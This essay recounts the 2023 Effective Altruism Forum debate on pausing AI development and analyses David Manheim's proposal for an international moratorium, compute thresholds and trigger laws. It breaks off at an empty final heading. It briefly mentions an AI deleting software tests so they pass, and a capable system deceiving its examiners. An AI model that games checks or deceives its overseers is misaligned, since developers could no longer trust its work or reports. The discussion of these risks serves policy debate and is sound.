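# David Manheim's "What's in a Pause?" and the 2023 debate on pausing AI

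## The 2023 debate on pausing AI

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum published invited essays debating whether to push for a pause in developing artificial intelligence (AI). The Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of them think advanced AI could cause human extinction. David Manheim, a policy researcher at the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a research and advocacy organisation in Israel, wrote one of the three opening essays, "What's in a Pause?". He argued against short or one-sided halts and for an internationally negotiated ban on dangerous models.

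### The open letter of March 2023

The idea of a pause had reached the wider public six months earlier, through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest language model, released about a week earlier, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Fortune (2023) reported that the first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company. The number of signatories later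 passed 31,000.

The wording of this request would have been an immediate problem for anyone trying to carry it out. The request covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, the Institute restated it as a halt on models "larger than GPT-4". Size and power are different tests, since a small model with better training methods can outperform a big one. To the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Institute replied that the total amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It didn't name a threshold, and OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took, so outsiders could only estimate where the threshold would fall.

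The length was also unclear, since "at least six months" sets a minimum but no end. The Institute wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability rules and public money for safety research. It conceded in the FAQ that all this would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would help build the political will. The letter also contains a much stronger principle, that developers should build powerful systems only once they have good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Taken literally, that is a ban with no end date. One signatory could therefore have meant a fixed-term pause, which ends on a set date, another a halt until regulators were ready, and a third no stronger models until somebody proves them safe.

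In *Deconfusing Pauses*, Gideon Futerman (2024) was still trying to separate two ideas that people confused in the debate. The first is a moratorium, which aims to prevent the most advanced AI for the long term and would require unprecedented international cooperation. The second is slowing development to buy time, which a single country can do with ordinary regulation.

### Terms and worries

Training compute, the measure the Institute used, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 32 years on a single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, or under twelve days on a thousand such chips. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) put the price of that much computation at around $1 million. Compute appeals to would-be regulators because big training runs need many specialised chips,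 which governments can track. But training methods improve, so a fixed compute limit allows more capable models each year.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, as GPT-4 was in 2023. Because this definition is relative, the threshold for a rule about frontier models rises as the field advances, unlike the fixed threshold in a rule about models larger than GPT-4.

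Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to make software pass its tests, and the system deletes the tests even though it could have fixed the software. Such a mistake is a nuisance in a chatbot, but the people in this debate worried about systems so capable that nobody could undo their mistakes. The main benefit they saw in a pause was more time for alignment research.

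Two worries weigh against that benefit, and the blogger Scott Alexander explains both in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his summary of the debate. The first is overhang, meaning hardware or methods that build up unused during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. If the price of chips per operation halves during a pause, a lab with an unchanged budget can start a training run twice as large as before once the pause ends. Capability then increases in one large step instead of several small ones. On this view, small steps are safer because developers can find and fix problems in a weaker system before they build a stronger one.

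The second worry is that a lab or country that pauses alone will lose ground to those that carry on, and the developers who care most about safety are the most likely to pause. In Alexander's example, America pauses, China does not, and China has caught up by the end. The Future of Life Institute used the same competitive pressure to argue for its letter. It said that labs might like to pause but feel unable to while their competitors continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve this pressure. To the objection that other countries would catch up, it replied that six months was too short for that. That may be true, but the Institute had already admitted that six months was also too short for the new rules, and its reply becomes weaker the longer a pause has to last.

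### The debate week

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism announced the debate on 8 September 2023. He modelled it loosely on Cato Unbound, an online magazine in which invited experts respond to a lead essay. Three essays were to open the debate on 16 September. Manheim would describe what a pause would include and how it would work. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a group that builds and studies openly available language models, would describe the risks of a pause. Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, would propose a specific policy. One author would then post each day, participants would comment on one another's essays, and Alexander would write the conclusion.

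Nine of the eleven contributors West had announced posted entries, according to the list on the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page. The list includes nothing by the other two, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and an anonymous professor. The six who followed the opening three were Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (with a point-by-point reply to Manheim), Barnett of the research group Epoch AI, the pause campaigner Holly Elmore, Quintin Pope of Oregon State University and, on 25 September, an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab. Manheim posted a second essay, on how a moratorium could fail, on 22 September. Forum users added their own entries well into October.

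Alexander thought there was too little debate, since most people "posted their manifesto and went home". The exception was the discussion under Belrose's essay, which has 167 comments listed on the EA Forum, compared with 10 for Manheim's. Most of the participants already took catastrophic risk from AI seriously, so their disagreements are weak evidence of opinion in the wider industry. None of the named participants came from a government or a Chinese institution, although much of the argument depended on what governments, particularly China's, would do.

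### Alexander's five positions

Alexander reported some agreement on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban frontier models, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4, and would leave smaller models alone or refer them to a regulator. They would enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export those chips to countries that didn't join the pause. People disagreed about whether this could work, whether it would help, and when to start and stop. Alexander sorted their positions into five groups.

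The first is the simple pause, in which companies would stop for six months or perhaps somewhat longer, as the letter asked. Alexander wrote that the organisers might have expected to find one person to argue for it, but "They couldn't", although many of the participants had signed the letter. He describes the request as a compromise that people signed to show support for various stronger positions. Most people also expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, in which case a six-month halt would stop nothing. Nobody thought the request was enough, but Alexander slightly overstates the lack of support for it, because Bensinger did call a voluntary, temporary halt a good idea, though far too small a one.

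The surgical pause is also limited in length, but its timing is chosen deliberately. Alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so on this view the pause should start just before AI becomes dangerous and last slightly less than the lead over the nearest careless rival. With a two-year lead, the pause would last just under two years. A single leading lab could in principle do this alone, by using its lead for safety work. But nobody may know when the dangerous point is near, or how big the lead is. Alexander includes in this category the anonymous lab researcher, who argued for a conditional pause that starts only if tests show a model to be dangerous. He also includes Stein-Perlman's analysis of when slowing down helps and when it hurts.

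Alexander places Manheim and Larsen under the regulatory pause, in which development stops until a capable regulator is in place and then resumes under its supervision. He argues for it by noting that regulators of nuclear power, medicines and San Francisco housing have blocked many good things along with the bad, and that someone who fears extinction might accept the same result for AI. The category fits the two proposals only loosely. Alexander credits Manheim with a fast track for harmless systems, which was Larsen's idea, and Manheim wanted bans on dangerous kinds of model to stay until reviewers were satisfied, no matter how long the regulator had been operating.

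Larsen wrote that he was not advocating a pause at the time. He wanted the US government to have visibility into AI development and brakes on it. For visibility, he proposed a regulator that tracks capabilities and risks, traceable models, and protection for whistleblowers. For brakes, he proposed licences for the most advanced systems, tracking of large computing clusters, tighter chip export controls, and emergency powers to shut down a dangerous project. Later, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would cap the compute that anyone could use without monitoring.

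That cap would have to keep falling. Larsen roughly estimated that the compute needed for a dangerous system shrinks by a factor of 2.5 a year as methods improve, while the compute available to labs grows fourfold. At that rate, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 2.6 × 10^23 within four years to give the same protection. This is also why a six-month halt alone did not interest him. Companies would stockpile chips, keep improving their methods, and run the delayed training afterwards. He expected a large jump in progress after the halt, though not a full return to the old path, because each successful model helps a company raise money for the next. One reader objected that nearly everything in the plan depends on how good the regulator is. Larsen's safeguards against incompetence and industry capture, such as expert advice and conflict-of-interest rules, only partly answer that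 objection.

Supporters of a total stop doubt that any regulator could oversee AI adequately, because a sufficiently capable system might deceive its examiners or be too dangerous even to test. Alexander named Bensinger as the defender of this view and described it as the backdrop to Elmore's essay. Alexander doubted that a stop could last more than a few decades, because chips and training methods would keep improving until people could train advanced AI on ordinary computers.

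Elmore wrote about how to win political support. She argued that people in AI safety had put nearly all their effort into working with companies and officials and had neglected protest and public campaigning, although the public was already on their side. She thought "Pause AI" was a short enough message to campaign on, and that it would shift the burden of proof onto companies to show that their products were safe. She cited YouGov polls from the week after the open letter in which 58 to 61 per cent of American adults, depending on the wording, supported a pause on AI research (a replication by the research group Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent), and one from August in which 58 per cent supported a six-month pause. But she wanted a global halt on frontier models for as long as it took to make them safe, a much larger demand than a six-month pause, so the August poll supports her position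 less than it appears to. She worried most that AI risk would become a partisan issue, though she expected that to happen whether or not people like her campaigned.

In an email that Alexander printed under his summary, Elmore also objected to his separating a simple pause from one tied to regulation, which she said relied too heavily on how critics of pausing framed the matter. She said most of the campaigners, herself included, wanted a long pause, during which alignment research might succeed or governments might pass effective rules, and which would keep people alive if alignment turned out to be impossible. Her complaint is fair, and it leaves hardly anyone in the simple pause category, although a famous letter still belongs there.

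Alexander put Belrose under "no pause" because Belrose thought a halt would damage alignment research and push development towards less careful actors. He left Barnett and Pope outside the five groups. Barnett feared that a pause, once begun, might never end, and opposed most versions of it while remaining open to some kind of licensing. Pope mainly feared that AI would concentrate power in a few governments or companies, and judged any regulation by whether it would make that worse.

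## The moratorium and first steps that Manheim proposed

In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), Manheim argued for one way to pause AI, a moratorium that countries would negotiate, under which nobody could build a potentially dangerous model until reviewers had approved it. He took the uncertainty about AI risk as given and asked what governments should do despite it.

Manheim first ruled out a short pause, because nobody could monitor it, and a halt by a single company or country, because it would favour the least responsible developers. The remaining option was an agreement covering many countries and the international corporations. He could not support any existing proposal for a pause, temporary or permanent, because nobody had clear criteria, the consent of the main actors or a reasonable way to monitor them. The steps he wanted from national governments would start to fill those gaps.

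### What the ban would cover

Much AI work would continue under the moratorium. Companies could keep running their existing systems, and academics could keep studying current models. Safety research could also continue, provided that it did not itself involve building something dangerous. Developers could build a new system if they first showed that it was low risk, but Manheim conceded that it was unclear how they would show this. That is a large concession because the whole scheme depends on such demonstrations.

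The most extreme cases were systems that Manheim expected everyone to reject, such as a self-driving AI that targets pedestrians, or AI for developing chemical or biological weapons. He added models that risk producing what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He also warned that larger models can gain abilities unpredictably and may therefore be dangerous by default, so he treated size as a warning sign of dangers that nobody has measured yet.

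Manheim borrowed from the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, to classify everything in between. The Act sorts applications of AI by risk, and he wanted international standards that would sort models the same way. Governments would ban models with unacceptable risks, require approval for high-risk ones, and let developers deploy low-risk ones freely. Models are harder to classify than applications, though, because they can have many uses. A program that ranks job applicants does one task, but a language model can write both cover letters and malware, so reviewers would have to judge everything it might do.

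Manheim deliberately left the exact limits to negotiation. He was worried about developers connecting models to any outside software and about the open release of models, but he thought that people with different views would have to negotiate whether to restrict these practices, as in any diplomacy. He was encouraged that most critics of a moratorium agreed that nobody should build dangerous AI. He counted OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic and even Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time and a well-known sceptic of AI doom, among those who agreed, and the investor Marc Andreessen as the exception. This agreement is limited, because LeCun and Bensinger could both accept the statement and still disagree about every large model that anyone actually plans to build.

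### Review before training and before release

Manheim argued that technology would soon outpace any fixed rule, so a moratorium needs a body that can make decisions and enforce them. Governments would agree beforehand that this body must restrict dangerous developments. Bans would have no end date, but safety experts on the body would relax the rules for one kind of system at a time, once they agreed it was safe.

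Six days later he compared the process to putting up a building. Officials check that a builder's design is safe and legal before work begins, and inspectors visit the finished building before anyone can use it. In the same way, reviewers would assess an AI system's likely risks before its developer could train it, and would test it before the developer could release it. Under Manheim's rule, work on a potentially dangerous system waits until a review finds it acceptable, whereas under the conditional pause that the anonymous lab researcher proposed, work continues until a test shows danger.

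The comparison makes the proposal sound more ordinary than a treaty on nuclear weapons, as Manheim intended. But the first of the two checks would rest largely on guesswork, because nobody can calculate from the plan for a training run what the finished model will be able to do, the way an engineer can calculate from a drawing whether a floor will hold.

In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander credits Manheim with "a monitoring agency like the FDA", the American regulator of food and medicines. Manheim's essay does not mention the FDA, and the reviewing body it describes is international. Setting up that body would give developers somewhere to apply but would not lift any ban.

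Manheim knew that such a body would take years to negotiate, and he did not want governments to wait for it. He compared the AI of 2023 to a fire in the basement that was already hurting the people there and would later threaten those in the attic. He suggested that readers who doubted there was a fire might still want a sprinkler system. The sprinklers stand for his first steps, which he asked at least the major countries to take at the national level.

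### Monitoring large models

As a first step, Manheim proposed that countries require reports from every group developing, deploying or using AI systems "larger than GPT-3", OpenAI's 2020 language model. Developers would register their training data and their methods for reducing bias and preventing misuse. They would also predict the model's capabilities in advance, which would at least show over time how accurate their predictions were. Smaller models in fields prone to misuse would also need monitoring, as would programs such as AutoGPT, which runs a language model in a loop to pursue a goal without supervision. Manheim thought consumer protection law already gave governments much of the authority they needed.

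Taken literally, the word "using" would cover every office with a chatbot subscription, and no agency could do much with that many reports. Later laws are far narrower. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the largest models must also notify the European Commission, assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

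In the United States, the states have acted first. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), from a news site on the payments industry, compares the laws of California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting time to 72 hours for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York has already opened registration for large developers. Part of Manheim's first step is therefore now law, but it applies to a few rich companies and hardly at all to the people who use their models.

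### Enforcing existing law

Manheim's second step was to enforce existing laws. Market manipulation and incitement to violence are illegal with or without AI, and he did not want "the AI did it" to become a defence. He also pointed out that the treaty on biological weapons obliges governments to stop anyone in their territory from developing such weapons, whether or not they use AI. He complained that governments had no capacity to investigate any of this.

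Until the rules were clearer, he wanted joint and several liability for developers, application providers and users, which would let a victim collect the full damages from any one of the responsible parties. Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool that illegally screens out older applicants, and a court awards the applicants $1 million. They could collect all of it from the company that trained the underlying model, and that company would then have to recover the employer's share itself. Manheim expected this threat to motivate companies to help write clear rules about who is responsible for what.

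The new state laws do little about liability. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but the fine is for breaching the Act's own duties and doesn't compensate people harmed by a model. Illinois has done more about the capacity to investigate. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the state's SB 315 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Manheim called the gap unacceptable in 2023, and the audits start in 2028.

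In the sharpest objection to this part of the essay, a commenter, tommcgrath, thought Manheim was conflating special-purpose AI with frontier language models. Manheim's example of AI for chemical weapons was MegaSyn, a drug discovery program that its makers had used to generate toxic molecules as a demonstration. A pause on frontier language models would not affect such a program. Supporting that pause would require examples of harm from the language models themselves, and tommcgrath knew of no compelling ones.

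Manheim replied that governments need to track compute for both kinds, and that programs like MegaSyn were reason enough to start. This only partly justifies monitoring, because a small specialised model needs so little compute that a system for tracking large training runs would miss it. It doesn't justify the moratorium at all, and tommcgrath repeated that halting frontier models would not reduce the harms of existing systems, though those harms are real. The essay is open to this criticism because Manheim cites present harms to convey urgency, but his strictest measure addresses future ones. Another commenter, Remmelt, took the opposite view, that fully enforcing existing law would itself prevent frontier models, because developers train them on copyrighted works and personal data. Developers have since trained much larger models under the same laws.

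The logical gap in Manheim's essay was real in 2023, but the strongest general-purpose models have since provided some of the missing evidence, which makes tommcgrath's request for examples easier to meet. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that his company's general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose "very real risks to cybersecurity". He expected biological risks to follow soon.

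### The trigger law

Manheim's third and most drastic step was for every country to immediately pass a law that would, from 2025, ban the training or deployment of any AI system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body with the power to reject applications had reviewed it. He admitted that the law would do nothing about the most obvious immediate harms, but he saw this as a reason to pass it. He argued that job losses, copyright and bias would otherwise take up all the attention in domestic politics, and that a law with a set date would keep the larger risks on the agenda.

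A trigger law gives even a company that dislikes regulation a reason to want the reviewing body set up quickly, because the company can't train its next model if governments fail to agree. Without the law, it would gain from every year of delay.

But the plan depends heavily on "every country" passing the law. If only a few had done so and no international body had appeared by 2025, those few would have stopped their own developers while the rest carried on, which is the one-sided halt that Manheim rejected. A clause suspending each country's ban until enough others had passed one would have avoided this, but it would also have made the threat much weaker. He did not discuss this choice. He hoped that governments might announce some of his steps at the British AI safety summit that November, though he already doubted that they would move so fast.

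No country passed a trigger law, and 2025 ended without an international review body. The state laws do not require approval before training or release, and Amodei groups all three under transparency. The EU has more power, since the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but it also lets developers train and release models without prior approval.

Amodei's essay goes further than any of these laws. He wants qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release. He models the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. In Manheim's comparison, this is the final inspection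 without the check on the plans, because a developer could train the model before any outsider had to approve it. The power to block a release would also be national, although Amodei wants allied democracies to coordinate their rules.

Amodei says he did not ask for this earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Manheim had a partial answer, since a trigger law sets only a size and a date and leaves the tests to the reviewing body. He also predicted that by the time people agreed about the risks, it would be too late to respond. Amodei does not think it is too late, but he worries that the first government measures are at least a year behind the technology, which gives Manheim's prediction some support. Amodei also has a stake in the timing, because a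 trigger law would have stopped Anthropic's own models from 2025 onwards.

### How large is "larger than GPT-4"?

Manheim used GPT-3 and GPT-4 as his two thresholds but never defined "larger". The word could refer to parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, or to training compute, and a model can be larger than GPT-3 by one measure but smaller by the other. Chinchilla, a 2022 model from the AI company DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, yet *GPT-4 Predictions* notes that it outperformed GPT-3. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice the figure for GPT-3. DeepMind would therefore have to register Chinchilla if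 "larger" referred to training compute, but not if it referred to parameters.

Regulators have mostly used compute to set their thresholds, and those thresholds can be compared directly. The GPT-3 figure comes from the same page, and the GPT-4 figure is Epoch AI's estimate, based on the hardware and the length of the training run.

| Line | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
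| GPT-3, Manheim's line for monitoring | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1/67 |
| EU line for models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 | about half |
| GPT-4, Manheim's line for the trigger law | 2.1 × 10^25 | equal |
| California and New York line for frontier models | 10^26 | 4.8 times |

The trigger law's compute threshold would thus have been about twice that of the EU's stricter rules and about a fifth of that in the state laws. The monitoring threshold is far below all of these. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3.

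Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of the largest models has 33 entries at or above 10^25 FLOP. Fourteen of them have estimates above GPT-4's, and another eight have no figure. These numbers are rough. Epoch AI's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it infers a model's compute from its test scores, and one of the fourteen, GPT-4 Turbo, is only five per cent above GPT-4. Grok-3 is more clearly above it, with about 22 times GPT-4's compute. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, within two months of when Manheim wanted the ban to begin.

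The total must be higher by now. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Adding the twelve models on the 2025 list that lie between GPT-4 and 10^26 gives more than forty above Manheim's line, or just over twenty in the conservative case. Training at GPT-4's scale has also become routine for the biggest companies. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete that many runs in a month. A body that had to review every model above the 2023 line would now spend much of its time on models well behind the frontier, unless it could raise the line.

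In a comment at the time, Lukas Gloor strongly agreed with the trigger law but noted that Manheim said little about compute caps elsewhere. Compute suits regulation unusually well because regulators can count it and restrict access to it, and two developers can't use the same chips at once. Like Larsen, Gloor doubted that a static cap would last, and suggested a "moving bright line" that labs with a proven safety record could get permission to exceed. Gloor also admitted that even a well-designed cap may not prevent a catastrophe if the decisive advances come from new methods rather than bigger training runs.

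Manheim answered that these were good points for a technical discussion of how to implement rules, but that it made little sense to focus on them while the question was whether to regulate AI or have a moratorium at all. This is a reasonable way to keep the debate on its subject, but it is in tension with the opening of his own essay, where he wrote that agreeing or disagreeing with a policy means little if the policy has no details. The definition of "larger" is one such detail, because it determines which models would be illegal under a law that bans anything larger than GPT-4.

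## Whether a short or voluntary pause would help

Manheim wanted a law with a date in it because he expected little from a halt that companies merely announced. He thought such a halt would be hard to monitor and would reward careless developers. He also thought that a promise by a single company or country would not be credible without assurances and would hardly affect the race between developers. He granted that six months of voluntary restraint might be a valuable signal, but suspected it would be a smokescreen for "keep doing everything and delay releases slightly". The campaign for such a pause had expanded the range of policies people could propose in public, but he thought it was otherwise a distraction.

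Two days later, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) agreed with much of the programme, including the need for an agreement among many countries. His main complaint was that Manheim dismissed smaller measures too easily.

### Bensinger's reply

Bensinger argued that humanity has little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI safe and will have very little time to learn once such systems exist. He therefore thought nearly any proposal was better than the status quo if it really halted progress towards them. He was not picky about further details, because "actually working" was already an extremely high bar. If the leading companies stopped, the world might gain years in which to set up an enforced global pause. Even a few months might be decisive, but only if governments used them to set up that pause.

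He also put more trust in promises. Scientists have restricted their own research before, as biologists did at the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and he did not think this had led to widespread deception. He would find it hard to be 95% confident that DeepMind had suspended frontier development just because it said so. But he thought 75% confidence would be fairly easy to reach if the statement was concrete and detailed, since hiding a clear lie would take a conspiracy of many people. That is a reasonable estimate for one company, but a joint pause needs every leading company to keep its word. If each of three companies has an independent 75% chance of having stopped, the chance that all three have is only 42%. Bensinger accepted that somebody would eventually carry on in secret, so promises alone would not be enough in the long run.

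Bensinger was not much worried about careless developers taking the lead, because he didn't think the future looked any brighter if a careful company got there first. He thought such a company might avoid destroying the world with its own system but could not safely use that system to stop everyone else, so it might as well shut down. Much of his reply depends on the premise that smarter-than-human AI built in the near future would almost surely kill everyone, no matter who built it. The anonymous lab researcher strongly disagreed with that premise, and anyone who gives careful developers a fair chance of success has good reason to care who is ahead.

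Bensinger's point about political support doesn't need the premise. Manheim had said that he could support no existing proposal, partly because the necessary actors had not agreed to one. Bensinger thought that good ideas often fail to gain support because people wait for others to agree first. He wanted people to say what they believe, rank the options, including the unrealistic ones, and only then discuss what is feasible. This is a persuasive argument about how to gain support, but public support doesn't supply the criteria and monitoring that Manheim also found missing.

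Bensinger wanted tighter restrictions than Manheim did on two points, one of which was the moratorium's exemption for safety research. He opposed a permanent blanket exemption because he expected successful alignment research to eventually produce insights that also make AI more capable, although he thought the most promising projects were worth pursuing for now.

The other was the exemption for existing systems. Bensinger pointed out that some staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, wanted to withdraw GPT-4 because nobody yet knew what other software might be able to do with it. This was not a priority for him, but he wanted governments to be free to ban systems of GPT-4's scale later, because better methods make the same amount of compute more effective. If methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year, as Larsen assumed, GPT-4's compute would be nearly sixteen times as effective after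 three years.

### A 50% chance against 10%

In the comments, Manheim wrote that he didn't understand how a pause of six months or two years would help unless disaster was closer than that. Companies that are confident of the end date keep building data centres, preparing training data and improving their methods, then combine the improvements into larger models once the pause is over. If a regulator might refuse permission to train, that spending could be wasted, so companies would have less reason to prepare.

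Bensinger replied that if smarter-than-human AI was only three years away, nobody would work out alignment in time, whether progress was smooth or sudden. If a two-year pause delayed the technology by only six months, governments would still have six more months to step in. A first pause might also make a longer one easier to propose.

Manheim would prefer a 50% chance of controlling AI after three years of continuous work to a 10% chance after a two-year pause followed by 18 months of work. In this comparison, the pause delays dangerous AI from 36 months to 42, but researchers have improving models to study for only 18 of those months.

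The drop to 10% is steep. If the chance of success rose in proportion to the time researchers spend working with models as they improve, 18 months would give them a 25% chance. Getting to 10% requires assuming either that two years of work on existing models achieve almost nothing and the rush afterwards does harm, or that the later months of a long effort count for much more than the early ones.

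The illustration also leaves out the chance that the pause leads to a longer one, the benefit that mattered most to Bensinger. If a lasting ban would raise the chance of success to 90%, a two-year pause would break even if it had a 50% chance of causing such a ban, since half of 90% plus half of 10% is 50%. That is a lot to expect of a temporary measure. But Manheim also described somebody who is 99.95% sure of disaster without a pause and 99.99% sure with one. For that person, a chance of about one in 2,250 of causing a lasting ban would justify the pause. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about how likely success is without a pause, and only secondarily about overhang.

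Bensinger gave no figure, but he wrote that on such short timelines "we're almost certainly dead". Manheim did not understand how anyone could be that confident, and said the forecasters with the best records tend to laugh at such claims. But he thought even a 0.05% chance of doom was reason to insist that outsiders check a developer's work.

Manheim also doubted that a pause would lead to a stronger one. Governments would need a lot of new evidence before they went further, and evidence arrives more slowly when progress slows. If the pause expired, capabilities might jump before governments could respond, which usually takes them years. This argument is his best answer to Bensinger, because it applies even if the chances of a good outcome without a pause are poor.

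Manheim and Bensinger agreed about the goal. Manheim wrote that if Bensinger's long pause meant an indefinite moratorium on larger models, then "I think we're agreeing", though it would need a global system of governance. Bensinger thought a pause could work if governments enforced it worldwide for several decades.

### What builds up during a pause

Belrose gave the most quantitative version of the overhang argument. Most pause proposals would let chip development continue, and between 2006 and 2021 the computation a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computation after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year one. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately. Belrose thought almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from such jumps, because researchers normally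 use one generation of models to help align the next, and a jump leaves them too little time. Lifting the pause gradually would reduce the problem, but Belrose doubted that governments would manage to do so.

The six-month pause proposed in the open letter would last a fifth of the 2.5-year doubling period, so a dollar would buy only about 15% more computation at the end of it (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). Cheaper chips are therefore a trivial objection to a six-month pause, though a serious one to a ten-year pause.

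Methods improve faster than chips get cheaper, and companies can also stockpile chips. Larsen's rough estimates show how much these add.

| What builds up | Growth per year | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar (Belrose) | 1.32 times | 1.15 times | 1.7 times |
| Better methods (Larsen) | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 6.3 times |
| Total compute available to labs (Larsen) | 4 times | 2 times | 16 times |

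Total compute already includes the effect of cheaper chips, so only the last two rows should be multiplied together. This gives a jump of about 3.2 times after six months and 100 times after two years. GPT-4 took about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3. On a logarithmic scale, the six-month jump is a little over a quarter of that step, and the two-year jump is larger than the step. Manheim worried more about hardware than about methods. On these figures, he was right if companies stockpile chips but wrong if chips only get cheaper.

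These are upper limits, because they assume that companies keep buying chips and improving methods as if there were no pause. Even at the limit, developers would only catch up to where they would have been without a pause, so dangerous AI wouldn't arrive any sooner. But researchers would lose the chance to study the intermediate models that the jump skips. Overhang is therefore a weak reason to reject a six-month pause, but a much better reason to reject a two-year pause with a fixed end.

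### Pausing later, on stated conditions

The anonymous lab researcher favoured a conditional pause over an immediate pause or uninterrupted development. Regulations would require a developer to stop improving a system's capabilities once standard tests showed it to be too risky, with some margin for error. Work could resume when the developer had enough evidence that the harm would not occur. One example used tests by ARC Evals (since renamed METR) of whether a model can copy itself and keep running without human help. A company would have to stop when its model could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability.

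The researcher expected a pause that begins only when a trigger is met to have several advantages over an immediate ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4. Alignment researchers would have stronger models to work on. Clearer evidence of danger would probably increase the will to pause, and so make the pause longer. More people would support it, and nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. The researcher acknowledged that a flat ban is easier to explain, harder to game and less likely to come too late, but thought a cautious enough trigger could make the risk of pausing too late tiny.

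The researcher read Manheim as wanting an unconditional pause now and an international regulator later, and mainly disagreed about the order, arguing that reviewers should evaluate a model after training, not before. Manheim replied that negotiating a treaty takes years, that his trigger law was in effect a pause delayed by two years, and that making it conditional "seems fine". But he argued that nobody could write a clear test for too much risk, so governments needed a size limit until a regulator existed to make such judgements. The researcher answered that a size limit is itself a test for too much risk. That is correct, and although a size limit is a crude test, officials can apply it before a model exists, while they can test a model's abilities only after it has been built.

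Stein-Perlman (2023), in *How to think about slowing AI*, reached a similar view about timing. He thanked Manheim for comments on a draft but did not discuss Manheim's proposal. He wanted more time before anyone deploys a critical system, meaning one that could cause an existential catastrophe if misaligned. He especially wanted more "crunch time", the period shortly before deployment, when he expected alignment research to be most productive. A temporary slowdown can delay the critical system but still shorten crunch time, if faster progress afterwards makes up part of the delay. Manheim's example of 42 months instead of 36 fits this pattern.

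For this reason, Stein-Perlman thought it would be bad for the leading labs to slow down together in 2023 but great for them to do so during crunch time. Slowing early would use up a lead they would need later. He thought a careful lab that slowed down alone would become irrelevant. He considered a strong global treaty great if its parties could define dangerous AI and verify compliance. He considered a short American moratorium bad unless strong policy followed it.

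Manheim objected in the comments that these scenarios describe end states but not who acts or how negotiations proceed, and that in geopolitics the process determines the result. Stein-Perlman agreed that describing end states is not enough, but thought it a necessary first step. Another commenter asked what would show that crunch time had begun. Stein-Perlman expected to recognise it about a year ahead from nearly dangerous capabilities, which leaves little time for a treaty that takes several years to negotiate. Some companies had said they would slow down when the time came. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander named OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind, and found such promises believable to varying degrees.

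### What developers said in 2026

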